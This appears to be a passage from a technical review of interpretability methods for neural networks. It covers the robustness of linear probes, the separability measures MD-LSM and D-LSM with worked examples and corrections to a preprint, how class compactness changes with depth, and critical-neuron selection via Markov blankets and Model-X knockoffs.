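Accuracy measures how many points fall on the correct side of the boundary, but not how far they are from it. Suppose the two classes form narrow parallel strips in one layer, each 10 units long and 0.2 apart, and tight clusters 10 units apart in another. A linear probe scores 100% on both layers, but a shift of 0.3 towards the boundary would move every point in a strip across it and no point in a cluster. The margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest point, is meaningful only relative to the layer's scale, since doubling every activation also doubles the margin.

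Manifold capacity, a measure from theoretical neuroscience, takes more of the geometry into account. It treats all the points of a class as one object. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes a version based on the smallest number of dimensions in which the objects are still separable after projection. A layer that needs fewer dimensions has a higher capacity. But capacity is also a single number, and *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) points out that classes can have the same capacity even if the groups of points inside them are arranged differently.

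### When the data change

Two probes that score about the same on data like their training data can score very differently on other data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answers were reliable. They scored the probes on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of the answers. For short answers from Gemma-2-9B, a probe on a middle layer scored 0.58 and one on the top layer scored 0.56 when the training and test data came from the same source. When the training data came from different tasks, the scores fell to 0.30 and 0.06. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer, which needs no probe, scored 0.64 in both cases.

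Those probes were small nonlinear networks, but Stacey and colleagues also fitted linear probes to each dataset separately, and these worked well. So the information was still linearly readable, but the boundary between reliable and unreliable answers differed from one dataset to another.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether true and false statements stay linearly separable when the text is altered. They added typos, translated the statements or changed their word order, and then fitted new probes to the altered text. On a set of simple statements, a linear probe of Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUC of at least 0.96, which fell as the text became less like ordinary text. The model's own true-or-false answers worsened even more steeply, which suggests that the probe's decline reflected a real weakness in the model. The two studies are compatible,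 since a new dataset can move the boundary between the classes, while distorted text makes the classes harder to separate at all.

Some changes to the input harm a probe more than others. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that probes for medical answers still worked fairly well after a change of style, but could fail when trained on one collection of exam questions and tested on another. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe that detects when a model mixes up details in its prompt still outperformed the model's own confidence in all six models under each of three changes to the prompts, with a mean advantage of 0.100. When two changes were combined, it did so in five of the six.

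A probe may also have learned a different label that happened to agree with the intended one in the training data. Fresh examples from the same source can't reveal this, so *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends testing on cases where the candidate labels disagree. For example, *False Sense of Security* (2025) changes "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread" to test probes trained to detect harmful requests. The change removes the harm but keeps the sentence pattern, and the paper concludes that the probes rely mainly on such patterns.

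### What a good score establishes

If a probe does well on examples it wasn't trained on, and clearly better than on control labels or an untrained copy of the network, a flat boundary in that layer's activation space predicts the chosen label for inputs like those tested. Later layers could therefore use the label. In a fully connected network, a single neuron in the next layer could compute the probe's score, because it starts from a weighted sum of the same activations. Interventions can test whether any neuron does so.

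An accuracy of 97% on new images estimates how well one boundary works on images in general. It therefore measures how close the classes are to being linearly separable, but doesn't prove that they are separable in the strict sense.

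## How is the degree of separability measured, and does it always rise with depth?

When no hyperplane fully separates two classes, accuracy counts each misplaced point as one error, however far it lies from the boundary. Two recent measures grade the overlap differently. MD-LSM counts the pairs of points in the wrong order. For a boundary that keeps all of one class on one side, D-LSM counts the points of the other class that also fall on that side. Researchers have used both measures to track how separability changes from layer to layer.

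### Counting pairs in the wrong order

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, introduced MD-LSM, short for Minkowski-difference-based linear separability measure. The Minkowski difference of two sets A and B consists of all the differences a − b between a point of A and a point of B. A direction w puts such a pair in the right order if w·a is greater than w·b, which makes w·(a − b) positive. MD-LSM is the largest share of pairs that any single direction puts in the right order:

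LS(A, B) = max over w of (number of pairs with w·(a − b) > 0) / (|A|·|B|).

The formula needs no offset, because an offset would cancel in the difference. The share is 1 exactly when the classes are linearly separable. If a hyperplane separates them, its weights score every point in A above every point in B. Conversely, if some w does this, a boundary halfway between the lowest score in A and the highest score in B separates the classes. Apart from ties, LS is the highest AUC that a linear score can reach on the two sets.

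According to Zhang and colleagues, finding the best direction is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. They derived a related measure that can be solved exactly, but it took too long to recompute after every pass through the training images. In their experiments, they therefore scored only the direction from the mean of one class to the mean of the other.

This shortcut can miss perfect separability. Suppose A contains the points (0,1) and (4,1), and B contains (0,0) and (6,0). A horizontal line separates them. The means are (2,1) and (3,0), so the shortcut uses the direction (−1,1), which gives scores of 1 and −3 to A and 0 and −6 to B. The A point scores higher in only three of the four pairs, so the shortcut's value is ¾. Multiplying each point's second coordinate by 10 is an invertible affine map, so it can't affect separability, but it changes the shortcut's direction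 to (−1,10) and the scores to 100 and 96 for A and 0 and −6 for B. The shortcut's value rises to 1.

### Counting intruders

The graded measure of Wei and colleagues, which the first section mentioned for its invariance, is the directional linear separability measure, or D-LSM. It starts from a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a hyperplane, including the hyperplane itself. The half-space must contain all of A, and the measure counts how many points of B are in it too:

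s(A, B) = 1 − (fewest points of B in any half-space that contains all of A) / |A|.

The value is 1 exactly when the classes are separable, and it is negative when the unavoidable intruders outnumber A. Swapping A and B can change it, hence "directional". The measures differ even on a line. Take A = {4, 5, 6} and B = {1, 2, 3, 5.5}:

| Measure | Why | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | A cut at 3.5 misplaces only the point 5.5 | 6/7 ≈ 0.86 |
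| Pair share (MD-LSM) | 5.5 lies above 4 and 5, so 2 of the 12 pairs are in the wrong order | 10/12 ≈ 0.83 |
| s(A, B) | Every half-line with all of A also contains at least one point of B | 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| s(B, A) | Every half-line with all of B also contains at least two points of A | 1 − 2/4 = 0.50 |

D-LSM is never higher than the best accuracy of a linear classifier. If the best half-space has k intruders, using it as a classifier misclassifies k of the |A| + |B| points, so its error rate is k/(|A| + |B|), which is at most k/|A|.

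The half-space must contain every point of A, so one stray point can greatly reduce s(A, B). If we add the point 0 to A in the example, every half-line that contains all of A also contains all of B, so s(A, B) drops from 0.67 to 0. The best accuracy drops only from 6/7 to 6/8. A single mislabelled image could have the same effect on a real class.

D-LSM is useful, however, when one small class is compared with all the others. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes with 500 training images each, so a classifier that always says an image is outside a given class is still 99.5% accurate. D-LSM falls by 0.002 for each intruder and can go as low as −198, so it reveals overlap that would barely change accuracy.

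### Errors in the MD-LSM preprint

A version of Zhang and colleagues' work appeared in the journal *Neural Networks* in 2026. The errors described here are in the 2023 preprint, and they affect what MD-LSM can be used to prove about depth and width.

The best accuracy can be lower than the pair share, although the preprint claims it never is. The example above fits the claim, but A = {3, 5, 6} and B = {1, 2, 4} are a counterexample. Only the pair 3 and 4 is in the wrong order, so the pair share is 8/9, about 0.89. The best cut misplaces one of the six points, so the best accuracy is 5/6, about 0.83.

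The mistake is in the proof, which removes as few points as possible to make the classes separable, then assumes that multiplying the remaining share of one class by that of the other gives the pair share. Removing the point 4 leaves all of A and two thirds of B, so the product is 6/9, but the pair share is 8/9. The product is only a lower limit, because the separating direction puts every remaining pair in order and may also do so for some pairs that include removed points. The preprint instead gives the larger of the two shares as a lower limit, which is also wrong because it would be 1 here.

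Since neither accuracy nor pair share bounds the other, they can move in opposite directions during training. This undermines the "synchronicity" theorem that motivated the measure. The theorem supposes that the readout is always the best possible one for the current hidden layer. It then states that an update to the weights improves the network's training accuracy exactly when it raises the layer's degree of separability. If the degree of separability means the best linear accuracy, this is true almost by definition. For the pair share, it fails:

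| | Best accuracy | Pair share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update: A = {3, 5, 7, 8}, B = {1, 2, 4, 6} | 6/8 | 13/16 |
| After the update: A = {4, 5, 6, 7}, B = {1, 2, 3, 8} | 7/8 | 12/16 |

Another theorem in the preprint states that no linear map changes MD-LSM. This is guaranteed only if the map is injective, a condition the preprint omits. For example, the first section's map, which destroys separability by dropping a coordinate, lowers the pair share from 1 to ½.

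A more basic problem is that the preprint's theorem on width doesn't show that a wider layer is more likely to increase separability, which is what Zhang and colleagues want to show. They prove that a random layer of H neurons increases it with a probability of *at most* H times a certain constant. This upper limit is compatible with a probability of zero, and once H is large enough for the limit to pass 1, it excludes nothing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they would have preferred a lower limit, and say that it is technically difficult to obtain.

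The theorem also assumes that a certain matrix is zero on average. The matrix is a vector times its own transpose, so its diagonal entries are squares, which can average zero only if they are always zero. The two class means must therefore coincide for every possible draw of the random weights. The version of the measure used in the theorem is then always zero after the layer, so the layer never improves it. The corollary on depth makes the same assumption for every layer.

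Width can still improve separability, although MD-LSM adds no evidence for this. Cover's count shows that more labellings become separable as the number of dimensions grows, and Wei and colleagues cite several proofs from 2022 onwards that relate the width of random networks to the separation they achieve.

### What an activation function can guarantee

Wei and colleagues prove a more useful limit, a minimum increase in D-LSM when a certain condition holds. One can check this condition before applying the activation function. The XOR network from the first section illustrates the result.

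Before ReLU, the two positive cases (A) are both at (1,0), and the two negative cases (B) are at (0,−1) and (2,1). A lies on the straight line between the two points of B, so any half-space that contains A also contains a point of B, and s(A, B) = 1 − ½ = ½. One of the best half-spaces is u·x ≤ −1, where u = (−1, 2).

| Point before ReLU | u·x before ReLU | u·x after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), class A, twice | −1 | −1 |
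| (2, 1), class B | 0 | 0 |
| (0, −1), class B | −2 | 0 |

Before ReLU, the half-space contains (0,−1) but not (2,1). ReLU moves (0,−1) to (0,0), which is outside the half-space, while A stays inside and (2,1) stays outside. The half-space now contains one fewer point of B, and A has two points, so s(A, B) rises by ½ and the classes become separable.

The general argument does the same with worst cases. For ReLU the new score follows exactly from the old coordinates. For a smooth function such as GELU, Wei and colleagues use ranges: a positive number t becomes something between t/2 and t, and a negative number becomes something between the function's minimum and 0. Adding up the worst cases over all coordinates gives the highest score that any point of A could have afterwards, and the lowest score that each point of B could have. The highest possible score for A serves as the cutoff. If every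 point of B that was already outside is certain to stay beyond the cutoff, and r former intruders are certain to move beyond it, then

s after the activation ≥ s before it + r/|A|.

A layer can also prepare the data for such a gain. Suppose A has points at −1 and 1 on a line and B has a point at 0, so no single cut separates them. If one neuron computes x and another computes −x, their sum before ReLU is 0 at every point. After ReLU, the sum is |x|, which is 1 for both A points and 0 for B. Wei and colleagues combine several such pairs to move chosen intruders out of the half-space, and calculate a sufficient width for this construction.

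They checked the guarantee on artificial data in 18,360 runs, all starting from s = 0.6, with ReLU, GELU and a similar smooth function called SiLU. The condition that all earlier exclusions survive held in 8,202 runs, and the real gain was never smaller than guaranteed. For the smooth functions, though, the guarantee failed to predict most of the intruders that moved out along the chosen direction. In the middle of the three kinds of data, it predicted only 14% of them for GELU and 10% for SiLU.

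In these runs, the activation function sometimes lowered s. On the same data, this happened in about 18% of the settings with ReLU, 4% with GELU and 3% with SiLU. In two thirds of the ReLU cases, the setting made all of ReLU's inputs negative, so ReLU mapped every point to zero. The settings came from an artificial grid, so these percentages don't estimate how often activation functions lower s in real networks.

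### What the curves over depth and training show

Zhang and colleagues tracked their measure in eight kinds of network, from simple fully connected ones to a vision transformer, mostly on the task of telling aeroplanes from cars. They recalculated it after each of 100 passes through the training images. In nearly all the networks, the measure rose along with accuracy, the two dipped at about the same times, and layers closer to the output had higher values. In most cases, the values for the hidden layers rose above those for the raw images after a few passes.

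The rising curves show that the class means move apart relative to the spread of the images along the line between them. This may well make the network's task easier, but it isn't an increase in linear separability. Zhang and colleagues calculated the measure on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images for the small networks and 500 for the large ones, and each image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. By Cover's theorem, any labelling of so few points in general position is linearly separable at the input. The exact pair share should therefore be 1 before the first layer, and it can't rise from there. The curves could rise only because Zhang and colleagues used the shortcut through the class means instead of calculating the exact share.

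One of the networks, a deep belief network, was trained in two stages. In the first, each layer built a statistical model of the layer before it, without using labels. After this stage, the measure was lower in every hidden layer than for the raw images. It rose quickly in the second stage, when the whole network was trained on the labels to classify. Zhang and colleagues explain that without labels, nothing in the first stage favours separating the classes.

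A drop in separability along the line between the class means doesn't show that the classes have become harder to separate in other directions. It also doesn't contradict the more favourable result Montavon and colleagues got for pretraining without labels, since their method allowed curved boundaries.

Wei and colleagues' vision transformer is a better test of separability itself, because they searched for actual boundaries on all 100,000 training images. The table gives the average number of intruders per class left by the best boundaries they found, recalculated from their mean scores. The network has 12 feedforward blocks.

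| Feedforward block | Random weights, before GELU | Random weights, after GELU | Trained, before GELU | Trained, after GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,354 | 33 | 694 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 488 | 12 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 246 | 11 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 12 | 68 | 11 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the trained network, almost all of the improvement happens by the first activation function, and the remaining eleven blocks add none by this measure. Even with random weights, the first GELU removes 99% of the intruders, but later blocks help less and less. Measured after GELU, the random network has the fewest intruders in the ninth block, about 9 per class, and slightly more in the last three.

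The search for boundaries can miss some that exist. The affine step before GELU is injective in this network, so D-LSM must be the same at its input and output. But in the second block of the trained network, Wei and colleagues found exact boundaries for 72 classes at the input and 173 at the output. The other 101 boundaries also existed at the input, but the search didn't find them. For the table, they took the better of the two results for each class. As with the probes on MNIST, some of the apparent rise between layers therefore occurs because the algorithm finds existing boundaries more easily in later layers.

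After GELU, the same 177 classes had an exact boundary in all twelve blocks, after both 20 and 200 passes through the training images, and in all five repetitions of the search. The other 23 classes had between one and four intruders each, and these numbers did not change either.

A limit of the network would be unlikely to stay so constant from the first block to the last. The cause may be a few identical images in the collection that have different labels, which no layer could separate. Each such pair would leave one intruder in each of two classes, so 20 pairs could account for all 40 intruders. Wei and colleagues do not test this. Their search is also incomplete, so some of the 23 classes may be separable.

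All these counts come from images the network was trained on. The later blocks may still matter for new images, as they did for the probes on ResNet-50.

### Deeper layers make classes more compact

Research since 2020 suggests that if the training images are already separable after a few layers, the remaining layers compress each class, moving its images closer together relative to the distance between classes.

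Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, observed that linear layers can mimic the role of the deep layers in an ordinary network. A linear layer can't create linear separability, so if it can mimic a deep layer, creating separability can't be the deep layer's main role. But a linear layer can bring the points of each class together by stretching some directions and shrinking others.

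Separability and compactness are easy to confuse because many measures mix them. In 2023, He and Su described a "law of data separation" based on the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them. With two classes, this ratio is the variance within the classes along the line through their means, divided by the variance between the means along the same line. They found that the ratio shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each layer of a trained network. For example, if each layer halves the ratio, ten layers reduce it about a thousandfold.

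Despite its name, the law isn't about linear separability. In the four-point example that opens this section, multiplying the second coordinate by 10 reduces the ratio from 6.5 to about 0.003, but a straight line separates the classes equally well before and after. Zhang and colleagues' shortcut uses the same line between the means, which is probably why their curves also kept rising with depth.

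A difference in what early and late layers do would explain how the number of exact boundaries can level off while the ratio continues to fall. Masarczyk and colleagues described such a difference in 2023 and called it the tunnel effect. In their account, the early layers of a very deep network make the classes linearly separable, and the later layers, the "tunnel", compress their output and add little to the accuracy. This compression can discard differences that don't matter for the training task but would be useful for other data, which fits the slight drop in the last layers that Zeiler and Fergus found on Caltech-101. Whether separability rises with depth therefore also depends on the labels, because the same late layers can leave the training classes perfectly separable and make other classes harder to separate.

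Compression can go further if training continues after the network has stopped making errors on its training images. Papyan, Han and Donoho named the result neural collapse in 2020. In the last hidden layer, the activations for images of each class converge towards their mean, and the class means become equally far apart. The readout's weights line up with these means, and the readout comes to assign each image to the class with the nearest mean.

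At that stage, every measure in this section gives the task's classes a perfect score on the training images, so the scores can't show differences between networks. Complete collapse would also erase all differences between images in the same class. If a network had learned only to separate even digits from odd ones, every 2 and every 4 in the training set would end up at the same point, and no probe on the last layer could separate them. Real networks may stop short of this and keep some subclasses distinct.

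## What makes a neuron critical, and how are critical neurons found?

A linear probe uses all of a layer's neurons at once, so its score doesn't show which of them a prediction depends on. Earlier research suggested that a small share of a network's neurons contributes most to its predictions. In *NeuCEPT*, Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) try to find this smaller set, which they call the critical neurons and define by the information the set carries about the prediction. They aim to limit the share of wrong selections, and then to group images by the selected neurons' activations.

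### Which neurons carry the information?

Vu and colleagues study one class at a time. They pass images of that class through the network and record each layer's activations and Y, the network's output score for that class.

For a set S of neurons, the mutual information I(S; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|S) is the number of bits by which knowing the activations of S reduces the uncertainty about Y. In the XOR network from the first section, with four equally likely inputs, it takes these values:

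| Neurons | Information about the output |
|---|---|
| x₁ alone, or x₂ alone | 0 bits |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 bit |
| h₁ alone | 1 bit |
| h₂ alone | 0.31 bits |
| h₁ and h₂ | 1 bit |

Neither of the two inputs is useful alone, but together they are sufficient, so scoring neurons one at a time can miss the important ones. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same example to warn against testing variables individually.

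In the hidden layer, h₁ alone carries the full bit of information about the class, even though no single threshold on it separates the classes. This is because mutual information includes patterns that a linear classifier can't use. It also doesn't reflect how the network computes its answer. The output is h₁ − 2·h₂, so setting h₂ to 0 would change the answer for (1,1) from 0 to 2. But h₂ always equals ReLU(h₁ − 1), so it adds no information once h₁ is known. A neuron can therefore be necessary to the computation without being critical in this sense.

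Because the method uses images of only one class, it can miss neurons that distinguish that class from the rest. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for every even digit and 0 for every odd one. This neuron may be the network's main evidence that a digit is even, but its activation never varies among the even digits, so it carries no information about their scores. The method is meant to find neurons that explain why some images of a class score higher than others, which suits a search for groups inside the class.

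To cover several layers, Vu and colleagues work backwards from the output. In the last hidden layer, they look for the set of neurons with the most information about Y. In the layer before, they look for the set with the most information about the neurons just found, and so on down to the input:

S_l = the set S in layer l that maximises I(S; S_{l+1}), subject to a limit on complexity.

Without the limit, the problem would be trivial, because adding neurons never reduces the information and so the whole layer always reaches the maximum. It is hard to find a small set that does as well or nearly as well. A layer of 84 neurons has about 2.8 trillion subsets of size ten, and the XOR example shows why we can't find the best subset just by picking the best individual neurons. Vu and colleagues point out that their problem includes feature selection by mutual information, which is NP-hard. Chen,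 Hong and Wang (1997), in *The Minimum Feature Subset Selection Problem*, proved a similar result for choosing the smallest sufficient set of features when learning from examples.

### The Markov blanket

Vu and colleagues replace the maximisation with a search for a Markov blanket. The blanket of Y in a layer is the smallest set of neurons that, once known, makes Y independent of the layer's other neurons. Those other neurons add no information about Y, so the blanket reaches the same maximum as the whole layer. But it may exceed the original problem's limit on complexity. For example, a blanket of 60 neurons doesn't solve the original problem if the limit is ten.

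In a neural network the definition becomes simpler, because each layer completely determines the output. Suppose we know the activations in a set S, and Y could still take several values. The rest of the layer then determines which one it takes, so Y still depends on the rest and S is not a blanket. A blanket is therefore a smallest set of neurons whose activations completely determine the output.

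Vu and colleagues cite *Bayesian Network Induction via Local Neighborhoods*, by Margaritis and Thrun, for the claim that finding the blankets is also NP-hard, but that paper presents a fast algorithm for finding them. The algorithm starts with an empty set and adds any variable that still depends on the target given the variables already in the set. When no such variable remains, it removes any variable that the others make redundant. The number of independence tests grows in proportion to the number of variables.

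The algorithm depends on assumptions that exclude cases such as XOR, where each input on its own is independent of the output. The algorithm would then stop at once and return an empty set. The tests also need a lot of data. Margaritis and Thrun note that each additional binary variable in the set doubles the number of groups into which the test splits the examples. Twenty binary neurons would give about a million groups, most of them empty in any realistic collection of images. The problem can therefore still be hard in general even though the algorithm is fast in favourable cases, and the algorithm wouldn't have been an easy solution for Vu and colleagues.

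### Treating each layer separately

The backward procedure is hard to apply in practice beyond its first step, because the target changes from one number to the joint activations of perhaps dozens of neurons, whose distribution is very hard to estimate. Errors in one layer would also affect the target for the next.

Vu and colleagues avoid both problems by searching each layer for the blanket of the final score Y. They justify this with a theorem that, in each layer, the blanket of Y lies inside the set the backward procedure would find.

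For the proof, let S₁ be the blanket of Y in the last hidden layer, and let S₀ be the blanket of S₁ in the layer before it.

1. The neurons in S₀ determine those in S₁.
2. The neurons in S₁ determine Y.
3. Hence S₀ determines Y, and the other neurons in its layer add nothing.

S₀ may contain more neurons than are needed to determine Y, but removing the superfluous ones leaves a minimal set that still determines Y. If the layer has only one such set, that set is the blanket of Y, so S₀ contains the blanket. The same argument works for any number of layers.

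The backward procedure and a direct search for the blanket of Y can select different neurons. Suppose three neurons in one layer have independent activations a, b and c, with a and c between 0 and 1 and b between 1 and 2. The next layer computes u = a + c and v = b − c, and the output is u + v. The backward procedure selects u and v, then a, b and c, which determine them. But the output equals a + b because c cancels, so the blanket of Y contains only a and b. Searching directly for the blanket seems better here, since changing c would never change the output.

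A corollary of the theorem concerns precision, the expected share of selected neurons that belong to the target set. A method's precision with respect to the backward solution is at least as high as its precision with respect to the blanket of Y. For example, if a method selects ten neurons and nine belong to the blanket of Y, those nine also belong to the larger backward solution, and the tenth may too. The corollary doesn't extend to completeness, because even a perfect search for the blanket of Y would miss c in the earlier example.

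This leaves Vu and colleagues free to use any method that can find the blanket of a single number with a guaranteed precision. They chose Model-X knockoffs, the method that Candès and colleagues present in *Panning for Gold*. (*Explainable AI for Network Intrusion Detection* uses it for the same purpose in a network that separates harmless from malicious internet traffic.)

### Knockoffs as controls

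An unimportant neuron will seem to predict the output if it is correlated with an important one. Candès and colleagues compare each variable, here a neuron, with a synthetic copy called its knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other variables but no connection of its own with the output. If the real neuron seems no more useful than its knockoff, its apparent usefulness could come entirely from its correlations with other neurons.

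Valid knockoffs have two properties. First, swapping any neurons with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the neurons and knockoffs unchanged. Second, the knockoffs contain no information about Y beyond what the real neurons contain, which is guaranteed if we make them without using Y. Shuffling each neuron's activations among the images would violate the first property, because it destroys the correlations between neurons. An unimportant neuron correlated with an important one would then easily get a higher importance score than its shuffled copy.

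If the neurons are independent, fresh random draws from the same distributions are enough. For correlated neurons with a Gaussian distribution, Candès and colleagues give an exact formula. For other distributions, they use an approximation that matches only the means and covariances.

The next step is to measure how useful each neuron and each knockoff is for predicting Y. One way is to fit a linear model to all of them together, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weak weights to exactly zero. This is the Lasso. The statistic for neuron j is

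W_j = |weight of neuron j| − |weight of its knockoff|.

Other measures of importance are allowed, including nonlinear ones, provided that swapping a neuron with its knockoff reverses the sign of W_j.

For a neuron that adds nothing to the others, W_j is as likely to be positive as negative, since nothing distinguishes the neuron from its knockoff. The number of such neurons with W ≥ t is therefore about the same as the number with W ≤ −t. This lets us estimate how many false selections a threshold t would admit, without knowing which ones they are. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false selections, or one minus the precision. To keep it at or below q, Candès and colleagues choose the smallest positive t among the absolute values of W for which

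(1 + #{W ≤ −t}) / #{W ≥ t} ≤ q,

where # means "the number of neurons with", and select every neuron with W ≥ t. The added 1 makes the rule slightly stricter than the bare estimate.

For example, suppose ten neurons have W = 5.1, 4.2, 3.9, 3.0, 2.6, 2.2, 1.8, −1.1, 0.9 and −0.4.

| t | Neurons with W ≤ −t | Neurons with W ≥ t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 8 | 3/8 ≈ 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 8 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
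| 1.1 | 1 | 7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 |
| 1.8 | 0 | 7 | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 |
| 2.2 | 0 | 6 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |

At q = 0.2, the threshold is 1.8 and the rule selects seven neurons. At q = 0.1 it selects none, because the ratio never falls below 1/7. Without the added 1, the rule would select the same seven even at q = 0.1, but the guarantee would be weaker because the number of false selections would be divided by the number selected plus 1/q. Candès and colleagues used this looser rule in all their simulations and found that the false selection rate exceeded the intended rate only slightly, and only when there was very little signal.

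*NeuCEPT* prints the formula with W ≤ t in the numerator, which must be a misprint for W ≤ −t. Every neuron satisfies W ≤ t or W ≥ t, so the printed rule would select either no neurons or at least 1/(1 + q) of the layer (about 83% at q = 0.2). In the example, it would select none.

### Neurons that determine each other

The theorem requires each layer to have only one minimal blanket. Vu and colleagues assume this, as researchers who work with graphical models usually do, and call the conditions needed for it very mild. Margaritis and Thrun mention an exception, when two variables are equal. Candès and colleagues give another, in which X₁ and X₂ are independent Gaussian variables, X₃ = X₁ − X₂, and the outcome depends only on X₁ + X₂. Any two of the three variables determine X₁ + X₂, so there are three equally good blankets.

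Such cases can break the theorem. Suppose one layer has neurons a, b and c = a + b, the next computes u = a and v = b, and the output is u + v, with every activation positive so that ReLU changes nothing. The backward procedure selects u and v, and can then choose a and b to determine them. But the smallest set of first-layer neurons that determines the output is {c}. A method that correctly returned c would have zero precision when measured against the backward solution {a, b}.

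Exact knockoffs wouldn't select c either. If the other neurons determine a neuron, exchangeability requires them to determine its knockoff in the same way, so the knockoff is identical to the original and W is exactly 0. Likewise, neither of two identical neurons can be selected, even if both are vital to the network, because each makes the other redundant. The precision guarantee doesn't cover such omissions.

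These relations are more common in a neural network than in most data. A convolutional layer that turns a 28 × 28 image into six grids of the same size computes 4,704 activations from 784 pixels. Before the activation function, at most 784 of these numbers can vary independently, apart from their constant offsets. ReLU complicates the relations by setting some activations to zero, but it can't create independent variation. The assumption is more plausible in a small layer near the output, though training may still produce nearly duplicate neurons.

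Near-duplicate neurons cause a milder problem. If two Gaussian neurons have a correlation of 0.9, and their knockoffs are equally correlated with their originals, each knockoff must have a correlation of at least 0.8 with its original. The knockoffs then resemble the originals so closely that telling them apart takes a strong effect or many images. Candès and colleagues recommend testing whether the outcome depends on a group of correlated variables instead of testing each variable. In their study of genetic variants and Crohn's disease, they grouped 377,749 variants into 71,145 clusters and tested one representative of each. The equivalent for a network would be to group correlated neurons before the selection.

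### Almost every neuron is in the last layer's blanket

Another difficulty is that, when no neuron's activation is determined by the others, the exact blanket contains every neuron with a nonzero weight. The score Y is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, plus an offset. Suppose we know every activation except h_j, which has the weight w_j. If w_j is zero, h_j doesn't affect Y. Otherwise, different values of h_j give different scores, so we can't work out Y without it. Candès and colleagues prove the corresponding result for logistic regression and related models, also on the condition that no variable is perfectly predictable from the others. A positive joint density over all the activations guarantees this condition.

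Ordinary training almost never makes a weight exactly zero, so in a layer of 84 neurons the blanket will usually include every neuron except those that never vary on the chosen images or whose values the others determine. When the blanket includes all 84, even ten neurons picked at random would have a precision of 100%, so the precision guarantee is uninformative.

A similar argument applies to earlier layers. If no neuron there is determined by the rest, the blanket includes every neuron whose variation can affect the score on these images while the rest are held fixed. A neuron that shifts the score by 0.001 is included along with one that shifts it by 10. The search was motivated by the idea that a few neurons contribute most to a prediction, but membership of the blanket doesn't depend on the size of a neuron's contribution.

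The length of a short list from the last hidden layer therefore mostly reflects statistical power, which is the chosen measure's ability to detect neurons in the blanket. For example, ordinary least squares could recover all the weights exactly, since Y is a weighted sum without noise. The 84 neurons, 84 knockoffs and offset give 169 unknowns, so 169 images would be enough if no column of the data is a linear combination of the others. Each knockoff would get a weight of 0, W_j would equal |w_j|, and the rule would select the whole layer even at q = 0.02. The Lasso, which penalizes nonzero weights, might select only 20 neurons from the same data.

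Those 20 may still be the most influential neurons, and finding them may be useful. But the guarantee is no reason to think the other 64 are irrelevant. Candès and colleagues were considering a different situation, where an outcome such as a disease depends on a small fraction of the measured variables and most selections could be wrong.

### What a precision of 0.9 covers

Even when the blanket is small enough for precision to be informative, the guarantee applies only to the selected set as a whole. Suppose the rule selects 50 neurons at a precision of 0.9, so five are false positives. All five could be among the ten neurons with the highest W, which would give those ten a precision of only 0.5. Neurons with a high W usually have a real effect, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the ranking is correct.

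The rule's ratio can't be lower than 1 divided by the number of selected neurons, so any non-empty selection must contain at least 1/q neurons. Vu and colleagues set the precision between 0.9 and 0.98 for LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for VGG, a much larger image classifier.

| Precision | q | Fewest neurons in a non-empty selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 (LeNet, highest) | 0.02 | 50 |
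| 0.9 (LeNet, lowest) | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.8 (VGG, highest) | 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.4 (VGG, lowest) | 0.6 | 2 |

The last hidden layer of a standard LeNet has 84 neurons. At a precision of 0.98, the rule would have to select at least 50 of them or none, so any critical set it found would contain more than half the layer. A researcher who then keeps only the top ten can't claim 0.98 for them, since the rule can't give a set of ten more than 0.9. At the lowest setting for VGG, on average up to 60% of the selected neurons may lie outside the blanket. The lower settings let the method select neurons in a harder case, but they make those selections more tentative.

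Precision is also an average over repeated uses of the method, so a false discovery rate of 10% is compatible with nine entirely correct sets of selected neurons and one entirely wrong set. The method also generates the knockoffs at random, so the result can change even when the data don't. Candès and colleagues ran their Crohn's disease analysis ten times on the same data at q = 0.1. They selected 18 clusters of variants per run on average, but 38 different clusters appeared at least once, and only five appeared in all ten runs. Researchers who report critical neurons should repeat the selection with new knockoffs and say how often each neuron appears.

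The guarantee doesn't cover missed neurons. A method that always returned an empty set would never make a false selection. Candès and colleagues describe a test that found more of the true variables than knockoffs did in their simulations. It redraws one variable at a time, given the values of all the others, and checks whether that variable's importance falls. With 600 variables, the test took about three years of computing time, compared with six hours for knockoffs. A layer of 84 neurons would take much less, but the usual way of combining such tests doesn't strictly control the false discovery rate when the tests depend on each other.

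### Estimating the distribution of activations

The knockoff guarantee is exact only if we know the joint distribution of the variables, but it doesn't require us to know how the outcome depends on them. Candès and colleagues consider this a good tradeoff in genetics, where researchers know much more about how genetic variants occur together than about how they cause disease. In a trained network, by contrast, the remaining layers specify exactly how the output depends on the activations, but nobody has a formula for the activations' joint distribution.

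Networks have one advantage here, because estimating the distribution requires only activations, which a researcher can collect from as many unlabelled images as are available. Candès and colleagues list plentiful unlabelled data among the conditions that favour their method. However, the images must come from the population under study, so fewer are available if that population is a single class.

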